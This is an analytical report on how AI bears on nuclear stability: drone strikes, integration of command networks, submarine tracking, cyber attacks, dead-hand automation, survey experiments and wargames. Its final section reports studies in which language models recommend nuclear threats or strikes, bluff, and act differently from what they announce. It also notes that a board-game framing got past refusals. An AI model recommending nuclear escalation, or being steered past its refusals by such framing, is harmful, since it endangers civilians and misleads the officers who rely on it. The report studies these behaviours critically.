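In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. Yet Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, probably in part because Ukraine has none, so Moscow had no reason to read the damage as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. If American drones did the same damage, Moscow would find it much harder to judge whether a nuclear strike was beginning.

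During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which a Pakistani institute describes as having AI-based guidance. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. The time was short because the missile was fast and the countries are neighbours, so AI guidance had little to do with it. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls India's action an attack on nuclear-related infrastructure, but Su and colleagues say only that the base was near the command centres. Though the conflict ended without nuclear use, Su and colleagues think the episode gave Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster.

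The United States is planning more entanglement. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services and to use AI to interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). The project has since expanded to include allies, and Maven is now a core part of it. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

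CSIS describes no nuclear function for Maven. But if nuclear commanders come to depend on the network that directs conventional strikes, an enemy that wants to stop the strikes will have a reason to attack part of the nuclear command system. An intruder or a software fault could also spread between the conventional and nuclear systems.

There is still a serious case for connecting nuclear and conventional systems. Nuclear orders would have more routes, and conventional planners could see which sites to avoid. The trouble at Minab was partly that two systems were not connected. Designers could keep much of this benefit and avoid much of the danger of relying on shared links by passing warnings about sensitive sites to conventional planners without sending launch orders over the same network. It is unclear how the Pentagon will connect the systems. CSIS notes that in April 2025 GAO found the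 joint project still had no guiding framework and no way to track progress towards concrete goals.

### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to fire first. Its confidence that it can retaliate depends largely on weapons that the enemy cannot find, such as missiles on submarines and trucks. AI could weaken that confidence by searching satellite images, radar data and underwater sound much faster than analysts can, and reporting a launcher's position before it moves. A government that expected to lose its weapons might use them early in a crisis, or adopt a policy of launching on warning. It might do so even if the enemy could not find them, because it cannot test the enemy's software.

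Most of the evidence concerns experts' fears. Su and colleagues cite a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which reported growing worry in China and Russia that better tracking would threaten their mobile launchers. A committee of Britain's House of Lords accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. In 2024 a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, quantum computing and new sensors could expose American submarines. It recommended adding road-mobile missiles, which Chinese researchers expect AI to make easier to find.

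Some governments are also changing their forces. China is building more silos and better early-warning sensors, and Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of its missile force, has said China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. SIPRI thinks one reason for the build-up is probably concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. This does not show that AI caused the build-up, and Su and colleagues note that nobody has directly linked AI to the early-warning work.

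Physics limits how much AI can help find submarines. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound. Software can pick out faint sounds that people would miss, but a quiet submarine may make too little noise to reach a distant sensor. Truck-mounted missiles are easier to see, but their crews can hide them in tunnels, move them between satellite passes and set out decoys. Crews can also try to deceive the software, since SIPRI considers machine-learning systems particularly susceptible to such attacks.

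An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation also has to destroy all of the weapons, or nearly all, before anyone launches them. If it has the same independent chance, *p*, of finding and destroying each of *n* launchers, its chance of destroying every one is *pⁿ*, and the average number of survivors is *n*(1 − *p*). The table uses invented values.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying all if *p* = 90% | Average survivors | Chance of destroying all if *p* = 99% | Average survivors |
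|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 200 | almost 0% | 20 | 13% | 2 |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers would still usually miss at least one, and a single missile may carry several warheads. That success rate would be extraordinary against moving targets. This fits SIPRI's judgment that large and varied arsenals will probably remain secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

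The calculation assumes that success against one launcher doesn't change the attacker's odds against the others. But a new way of detecting submarines might expose a whole class of them at once, and a new decoy might hide them all. A country that keeps submarines, mobile missiles and bombers is safer from a breakthrough in detection because the same method is unlikely to work against all three.

Better surveillance can also make war less likely. A government that sees an enemy's launchers still in their garages has less reason to fear an imminent attack. Countries also use reconnaissance satellites to check compliance with arms control agreements. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Without it, each side must rely more on its own intelligence to count the other's weapons. An inspector can learn a lot from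 a week-old image, but an attacker needs to know where a launcher is now, so occasional, reliable counts are much less threatening than continuous tracking. However, the same satellites and software may be able to provide both.

### Cyber attack and forged information

AI can help attackers look for weaknesses in software and run more intrusions at once. If attackers enter a network that supports nuclear command, the victim may detect the intrusion but not know whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. A government that suspects sabotage may fear that its missiles will not launch when ordered. It then has the same reason to act early as a government whose submarines the enemy has found.

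Su and colleagues describe a dialogue in which Chinese and American experts identified several versions of this danger. Spies might enter nuclear command networks to collect intelligence. An attack on a system with both civilian and military users might accidentally affect nuclear operations. A third party might stage an attack to provoke a conflict between two nuclear powers. Countries without nuclear weapons could also acquire such tools. Su and colleagues suggest that if Japan came to doubt American protection, it might seek ways to disrupt an enemy's radars and communications, which China or North Korea could see as escalation.

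Official policy makes the last step more plausible. In 2017 France acknowledged that cyber and space incidents might cross the nuclear threshold. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 said the United States would consider a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", which Su and colleagues read as including cyber attacks. Such statements are meant partly to deter, so they are weak evidence of what a president would do. Otherwise, the case for this route depends largely on hypothetical scenarios.

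Forged information could mislead officers without any intrusion into computer systems. For example, someone could use AI to fabricate a recording of an enemy general ordering preparations for a nuclear strike. The recording would not affect radar readings, but it could change how officers interpret them. Officers have far more reason to believe a single alarm in a severe crisis than in calm times, and a convincing forgery could make them think they are in such a crisis.

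The forger would still need a false alarm at the right time or a way to cause one, and a second independent sensor would probably expose the false alarm. A fabricated report may be more useful in a slow crisis, when leaders are judging an enemy's intentions over several days and the forger needs no alarm. But the leaders would have time to trace the recording and look for other evidence, and defenders can also use AI to search for forgeries and intruders. SIPRI suggests military hotlines, which would let a leader ask the other side about a suspicious message or intrusion. A government planning an attack would deny it, so an answer would help most if the two sides had already agreed on something they could check.

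## Automated launch and delegated launch authority

A government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders or cut their communications may arrange retaliation in advance. Under pre-delegation, leaders authorize commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, and the commanders judge whether those circumstances have arisen. Under automatic delegation, a machine checks for those circumstances and, if it detects them, passes launch authority to a junior officer, who still decides whether to launch. Under automatic launch, the machine fires the missiles when it detects those circumstances. Writers often call both automatic systems a "dead hand", although only automatic launch removes the last human decision.

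American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in *Out of the Loop*. With pre-delegation, an enemy could expect retaliation even if it killed the president. But it also weakens negative control, because more people can start a nuclear war. A rogue officer could start one, and so could an honest commander who cannot tell whether the enemy has destroyed headquarters or a fault has cut communications. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that accidental nuclear use is more likely when states have pre-delegated authority and put their forces on alert, and that fear of cyber attack could push them to do both.

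### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system for automatically delegating launch authority. The leadership would switch it on only if it feared losing the ability to command its forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Perimeter then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors registered one, the system checked whether its communications link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, Perimeter treated this as a sign that the leaders had been killed and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

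Accounts differ on whether a person would have made the final decision to launch. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a system that would have launched all the remaining missiles by itself. The historian David Hoffman called Perimeter "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order, but "automated" could refer to the decision to fire or only to sending the orders afterwards. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) uses the word "semiautomated", which fits the more detailed account with an official in the bunker.

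That official might have been a weak safeguard. He would have known that the sensors had registered an explosion and that contact with Moscow had been lost, but he would have had few ways to find out more. A single bomb in Moscow could have caused both, whoever set it off. But a false satellite warning could not have triggered the system, because Perimeter required an actual explosion. The system may also have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who trusted it to retaliate even if they were killed could wait out a doubtful warning.

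Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on "combat duty", and Viktor Yesin, who led those forces in the 1990s, later described it as improved and working.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Lowther and McGiffin, suggested going further than the Soviet Union had. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they imagined a president choosing responses to various attacks in advance. AI would then detect an attack, choose the response that fitted it and order it. They noted that this would differ significantly from Perimeter because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack. It would therefore be an automatic-launch system that acted on warning, without waiting for an explosion.

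Ballistic missiles already leave the president very little time to respond, and Lowther and McGiffin begin their case by predicting that newer weapons will leave much less. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and an engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, however, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so the enemy would have to launch it from fairly close by.

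In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied to Lowther and McGiffin that the strategic situation had hardly changed. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile but slower over a long flight, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could strike a port but could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Submarines could surprise Washington with cruise missiles fired from close range, so this part of Lowther and McGiffin's concern is real, but Soviet submarines already posed that threat in the Cold War.

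They then argue that an enemy who expects the president to run out of time may no longer fear retaliation. But the United States always has missile submarines at sea. A president who missed a six-minute deadline might lose bombers, silos and perhaps his or her life, but most of the submarines would remain. They would be of little use if nobody survived to send them an order. That is a reason to protect the chain of command, which does not require a machine that decides to launch. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, redundant communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight and letters of last resort like Britain's.

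Lowther and McGiffin also consider three alternatives to AI and find serious drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as missiles carried by road and rail, and retaliate afterwards, but it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans and possibly the loss of its leaders. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, which they call "antithetical to American values". Or it could place missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders would have equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control, but this fails if either country refuses. The objection to the first alternative also applies to their own proposal. Automatic retaliation does not stop warheads already in flight, so it would save American lives only by deterring the attack.

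Finally, the software has to be good enough, and Lowther and McGiffin are cautious on this point. They note that a program can master the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They write that AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a planned option. Their article therefore moves between proposing to replace the president's decision during an attack and proposing to speed it up. Schwartz and Horowitz find that very few scholars support automating nuclear use.

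On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. An automatic system that acted on such warnings might have launched. The Soviet Union also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators entered selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and the biased results contributed to a nuclear scare during a NATO exercise the same year.

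O'Brien is more worried about data during a war. An enemy will try to feed false information to sensors beforehand, and fighting may then destroy the sensors and the networks that carry their readings. Launch software would have to act on partial and possibly false data, whereas a Go program always has the position of every piece. Software set to launch on weak evidence might start a war by mistake, but waiting for strong evidence would use up the minutes the software was supposed to save.

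A hacker might also fake an attack to start a war between two enemies, or disable the system before launching a real attack. Schwartz and Horowitz note that disconnecting a system from the internet does not fully protect it, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility showed. A mistaken launch also could not be reversed, whereas the American stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off it within minutes.

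A hypothetical example shows roughly how reliable automatic launch would have to be. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 1 in 1,000 a year, an automatic system would halve it, and a mistaken launch would be as bad as an attack. The system would then prevent one attack every 2,000 years on average, so it would do more good than harm only if it made less than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years on average. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that the rate was that low, its operators would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch. If the chance of attack without the system were lower than 1 in 1,000 a year, the system would have to be even more reliable.

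O'Brien does want AI to help analysts. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963. Meanwhile, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba, which probably had nuclear warheads on it. Software that connected the photographs sooner could have warned them while leaving every decision to people.

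Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time available for a decision, whichever remedy the country chose. In a reply to critics, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) called the argument "far more nuanced" than its title. Lowther and McGiffin (2024) renewed the argument in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, presenting AI as a partial answer to doubts about whether a president could decide in time.

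### Threats that tie one's own hands

A government might also automate its weapons to frighten an opponent into giving way. The reasoning comes from Thomas Schelling, an American strategist who wrote about nuclear bargaining in the 1960s and looked for ways to make nuclear threats believable. An opponent that can retaliate may doubt such a threat, because carrying it out would be close to suicide.

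One way to make a threat believable is to give up the ability to back down. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Another way is to create a risk that neither side fully controls, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". He imagined two mountain climbers roped together, neither of whom would believe the other's threat to jump. A climber who edges closer to the drop makes a fatal slip more likely, and the other may give in to end the danger.

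An automatic launch system could commit a government to carrying out a nuclear threat. A leader who fears dying can change his or her mind when the moment comes, but a computer will carry out its instructions. For the threat to work, the opponent must know about the system and believe it might be switched on. A government would find it hard to prove that it had given up control, since a leader could keep a secret override. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that it might demonstrate the system, announce it publicly or describe it in private messages. It might also prefer to leave some doubt about whether the system is on, which would make it easier to back down. If both sides commit themselves in this way, neither may be able to back down, and the crisis could end in nuclear war.

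A simple calculation shows another limit. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if the target defies the threat, and *a* the chance of an accidental strike if it gives in. If a strike would cost the target *L* and giving in would cost *V*, a target that weighs only these risks will give in when

(*p* − *a*) × *L* > *V*.

Automation helps the threatening state only if it raises the chance of launch after defiance more than the chance of launch after compliance. The threatened state has less reason to comply if it thinks the machine might launch anyway. Fear of an accidental launch can still help the threatening state if compliance would persuade it to switch the machine off.

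### Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more persuasive. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member where Britain leads the alliance's force, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin is still in power and the war in Ukraine ended in 2025. Russia was a natural choice for the threatening country because of its earlier nuclear threats and its Perimeter system. It has also made no public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France.

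Both versions of the threat said that Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon against NATO military or civilian targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe "at the first sign NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft" against Russian forces in Estonia. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it instead, and Russian AI would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

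The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, who each read one of the two threats. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Its threats left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. The third, in October 2024, used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read both threats in random order.

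Schwartz and Horowitz measured credibility by asking respondents for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They measured effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support British use of missiles or strike aircraft anyway. The table compares the automated threat with the non-automated one.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
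| Credibility: expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference; about 39% for both |
| Effectiveness: support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch if NATO does not cross it | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Automation made the threat more credible to both public samples, but its effect on support for crossing the line was less consistent. In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line under an automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent under a non-automated one, though between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it. The second sample differed in the same direction, but the difference could have been due to chance. MPs did not think automation made a strike more likely, yet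 their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat, a difference of roughly ten people.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' answers. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The study tested neither. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) told general readers that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This was a simplification, because only the first public sample showed clear effects on both measures.

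The public's fear of accidents makes this result harder to explain. In the first sample, automation raised the expected chance of a strike after defiance by 12.3 points, and the expected chance of an accidental strike without defiance by slightly more. On those averages, the gap between *p* and *a* did not widen, so the simple calculation does not explain why people would become more willing to yield. They may have assumed that yielding would end the crisis and get the machine switched off, or they may have found the machine frightening.

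Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automated threats might backfire. They expected the public to see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and oppose nuclear disarmament more strongly than after a non-automated threat, but found no significant difference on any of the three. Explicit nuclear threats in general did provoke a backlash. The 2025 version of the paper reports that respondents first read a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, explicit threats of either kind made Russia seem more threatening, raised support for a significant increase in defence spending and lowered support for disarmament.

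Explicitness also had a larger effect than automation on how the public saw the threat. In the first sample, 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent after the vague warning and 45 per cent after the explicit threat. Leaders are often reluctant to make explicit threats, so a government that now relies on hints would face the backlash if it announced an automatic system. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask MPs about this backlash.

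Survey answers are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do in a real crisis. Respondents had no advisers, no discussion and no responsibility for the result, and most MPs are not nuclear experts. Showing MPs both threats makes a small sample more informative, but it also draws their attention to the difference between them. More importantly, in the survey scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing, and its doubts could remove much of the effect. The experiments do show that a leader bent on coercion might see some advantage in automation, though the MPs' estimates suggest it would be modest.

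### Wargames on cyber threats to nuclear command

A government might also turn to automation because it fears that hackers will block its orders. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied this in wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. The games began at the US Naval War College, then moved to universities, laboratories and other sites, including some in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise.

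Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising there and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded the players' country and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions and explaining their strategy. No opposing team responded, so Schneider and colleagues could compare plans directly.

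Teams were randomly assigned different cyber positions. Some learned that they had a way into the enemy's NC3 that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. Some learned that the enemy had the same ability against them. Others were in both positions or neither.

| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
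|---|---|---|
| Could attack the enemy's NC3 only | 41% | 21% |
| Could attack, and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second. Vulnerable teams did not rush to fire before they lost control, contrary to a common fear about cyber attack. Many players said that their vulnerability made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Teams that could attack the enemy's network were more aggressive. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that could attack but were not vulnerable did so, as did 92 per cent of those that could attack and were also vulnerable. Many combined the cyber attack with conventional strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces. The groups were small, with about 29 teams in each, so 21 per cent is only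 about six teams.

Vulnerability led to a different danger, because some teams planned to pre-delegate or automate launch authority to make sure they could still retaliate. One wanted to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another would have told lower-level commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and would have told the enemy about these orders. A third planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Schneider and colleagues quote these plans but don't say how many teams made them, so the games show that the idea occurs to people under this kind of pressure but not how often.

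The order to retaliate after an attack on NC3 is more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, because commanders could launch after a cyber attack alone. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion as well as a lost link. A commander who lost contact because of a software fault might mistake the fault for an attack. The threat might still deter hackers, as the team intended, but only those who knew about it and could tell which networks carried nuclear orders.

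The games probably exaggerate the pressure to automate. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave players an unusually powerful cyber weapon that would be unlikely to work except against a highly centralised network with few backups. Real officers may also view delegation differently from the mix of officials, academics, students and business people who played. To protect communications while leaving launch decisions with people, Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more routes for orders, so that no single intrusion can cut leaders off. In her later article, Schneider finds that such networks resist cyber attack best when governments also keep nuclear and conventional systems apart, but that this is the least efficient and most expensive way to build them.

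## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A commander might ask a machine for advice even if they would never let one launch a missile. The Pentagon is already building advisory tools for conventional war. According to Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the Defense Innovation Unit chose a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril in 2025 to build Thunderforge, which will use language models to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. To find out what such tools might recommend near the nuclear threshold, researchers have given simulated crises to commercial models and recorded the answers.

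### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues published the largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international security. The team came from CSIS and from Scale AI, one of the companies building Thunderforge.

In 76 of Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The model picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios concern arms control, another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the decision-maker's role, and in some versions they added that the country's survival was at stake and that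 a nuclear strike was possible. They asked every version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. No answer counts as correct, and the main score is the share of escalation answers that choose a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

That share ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it.

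When asked each escalation prompt five times, models gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of prompts, and on 24 per cent their answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation, and one who asks five times still has a 33 per cent chance of missing it. Gemini gave the most consistent escalation answers but also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

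The country being advised mattered more than the added sentences about survival and nuclear strikes. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. The added sentences clearly raised the rate for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points.

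A model's behaviour in a crisis also did not reliably predict its other advice. GLM and Gemini both declined to cooperate on arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models on escalation. All eight models almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons.

### Payne's crisis games

Each question in the benchmark stands alone, whereas in a real crisis one decision leads to the next. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 whole crises against each other or themselves. In each crisis, the two players led imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to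 a nuclear attack on cities.

By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. The count includes every action at that level or above. Two of the higher actions only threaten cities, without firing a weapon, so the true figure may be a little lower. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the enemy seemed about to strike. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but a rule that simulated accidents turned its choice into an all-out attack.

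Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, replies that no model chose actions at or above the tactical level more than 11 per cent of the time. Both claims can be right, because a game counts as nuclear after a single use. If each side had a 5 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, about 81 per cent of 16-turn games would include nuclear use.

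GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that safety training makes the model unlikely to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat can override this training. But the scenarios with deadlines also described different and often graver dangers, so the games do not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

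The other models also failed to predict the change. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, noting that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened. On that same turn, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes. An officer who asks a model to predict an enemy's next move could get a similarly mistaken forecast, based on how the enemy behaved before it became desperate.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules give territory each turn to the side that takes the more escalatory action, so a concession loses ground and gains nothing. The prompts also encourage escalation. In one, the model is told that backing down will cost its country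 its allies, and in another that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". The accident rule could only make an action more violent, and it did so 46 times. Still, the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

### Earlier studies

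The first studies of this kind used much weaker models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in at most about 0.2 per cent of their actions. The rate was about 7 per cent for a raw version of GPT-4, which had not yet been trained on people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and less harmful. One reason it gave for a nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

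In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues at Stanford had 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, play out a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and asked three OpenAI models to simulate such teams. The game had no nuclear option. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for the newer GPT-4o. The results were mixed, although Payne cites the study as showing that models are significantly more aggressive than experts. In the first move, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were more inclined to let an AI weapon pick targets.

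The models simulated disagreement between people poorly. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the simulated decisions, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A planner who used such a model to rehearse a cabinet debate would probably hear too little dissent.

The 2026 models reason far more coherently than the raw GPT-4 did, and in Payne's games they bluffed and kept track of each other's reputations. It is hard to say whether they are more or less likely to recommend nuclear use, because the researchers changed both the game and the models.

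### From a game to a real crisis

The design of a test can affect the results more than the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 produced very different results across this test and the two larger 2026 studies.

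| Test | Situation given to GPT-5.2 | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | A single decision for a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | A crisis in which time runs out | 100% of games |
| Touchent | A last move, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs in English |

The percentages are not directly comparable, since a game contains many decisions and Payne's count includes some threats. Even so, they show that no single figure measures GPT-5.2's general readiness to recommend nuclear use. Models also differed within the same test. When their side was already winning and had no need to launch, four of Touchent's nine models launched in every English run, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

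Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model launches. In that same winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When Touchent kept the English prompt and added an instruction to reason in English, the rate rose to 93 per cent; with an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37 per cent. When Sonnet reasoned in Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike, although the prompt did not.

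Wording can also restrain a model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear use. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in could have scored very well. An alarmed officer's wording might also make a model escalate more, since adding fewer than 50 words was enough to make it escalate less.

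The list of options also limits the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of the latter proposed conditional cooperation. A real government can also consult its allies, send a private message or ask for more information, but the benchmark did not offer these options.

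A familiar objection to wargames with human players is that nobody dies in them, and people may act more cautiously when they are afraid. Payne suggests that the taboo against nuclear weapons may rest partly on that fear. A language model is in no danger in either a game or a real crisis, so only the text it receives differs. That text can affect its response. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but would answer when the same decision was a move in a board game. Games may therefore exaggerate what a model would tell an officer in a real emergency. They are a better guide to the advice it would give in an exercise, and plans prepared in exercises can shape the options available later.

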